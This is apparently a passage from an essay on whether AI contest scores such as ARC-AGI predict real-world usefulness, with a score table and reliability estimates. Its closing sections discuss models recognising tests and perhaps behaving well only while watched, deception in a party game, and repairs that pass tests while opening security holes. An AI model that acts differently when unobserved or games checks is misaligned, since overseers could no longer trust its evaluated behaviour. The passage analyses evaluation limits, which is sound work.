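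The small model is arguably more impressive because it starts with almost no knowledge and learns from few examples, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet designed ARC to measure. But each ARC puzzle is a small variation on one activity, finding a rule that changes a grid. A fairer test would give both systems a different kind of problem and measure how much new data and engineering each needs to solve it, and the small model might need a complete redesign.

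Many contest entries may not carry over to practical work. According to The Decoder, an observer raised this objection to Poetiq's ARC harness. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver is specialized, but that the larger system behind it is for general use. That may be true, but the ARC score measured the solver, so it is little evidence about the larger system.

### When contest methods worked elsewhere

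OpenVaccine is the clearest success, because its methods for predicting RNA breakdown also worked on much longer molecules. The contest task was a sample of the practical work, and the chemistry is similar in longer molecules. Solving ARC's coloured grids has no practical use in itself, so an ARC method would have to work on tasks much less like those in the contest to be useful.

Case and Danger took one such step by adapting AlexNot, their puzzle solver without a neural network, to look for equations in sparse and noisy measurements. They report that this version rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. They reused the idea of searching for the shortest explanation but had to build a new version of the solver, and a known equation is easier to check than a new one.

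The ARC Prize Foundation argues that its tests also predicted practical usefulness. Its technical paper credits ARC-AGI-1 with identifying the arrival of reasoning models, which later made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex useful. The timing is consistent with this claim, but models were improving on many tests at once, so scores on a test with no special connection to programming could have risen in the same period.

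The evidence against easy transfer includes results from the foundation's own tests. A model that does well on its grids can fail almost completely at its games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |

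Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which squares a model's efficiency, and some may come from the harness. Even with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, more than 30 times the score of Inkling 2 Small, which was only 12 points behind on the grids. If a high score on one hidden test is such a poor predictor of the score on another from the same organizer, it is weak evidence of how well a model would work in an office or laboratory.

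No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well scores in these contests predict success at practical work. A researcher could test 20 systems on both a contest's tasks and a set of real jobs, such as repairing software for paying customers. The correlation would have to be above 0.44 to be statistically significant. The systems should also have been released at about the same time, because newer models tend to be better at everything and a high correlation might otherwise reflect only differences in age.

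### Reliability, unobserved behaviour and harm

Most contest runs last a day or less and can miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has an 89% chance of not appearing in a test of 120 tasks. Small error rates also add up in long jobs. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

A score can also go out of date. An offline program stays the same, but the work people give it may change. A company can update a commercial model after the test, and its customers may not notice until something goes wrong.

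Contests reveal even less about how a system behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test. Models in ARC-AGI-3 can tell that they are playing a game, and Gemini 3 Deep Think apparently recognized ARC's grids. A model that behaved well only during tests would probably behave well here too. The games also offer few chances to misbehave, since they contain no private data to steal and no user to mislead. Werewolf does reward deception, but skill at lying in a party game doesn't show whether a model would lie to a customer.

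The harm a system does barely affects its score. *ARC-AGI-3* names risk as one of the resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, but measures it only through the number of actions. A reckless move therefore counts the same as a careful one, and a player who makes a disastrous mistake can restart the level. The Konwinski Prize subtracted points for wrong repairs, but the penalty was the same for a repair that did nothing as for one that would have deleted a user's files. A repair that passed the tests but opened a security hole would have earned full credit.
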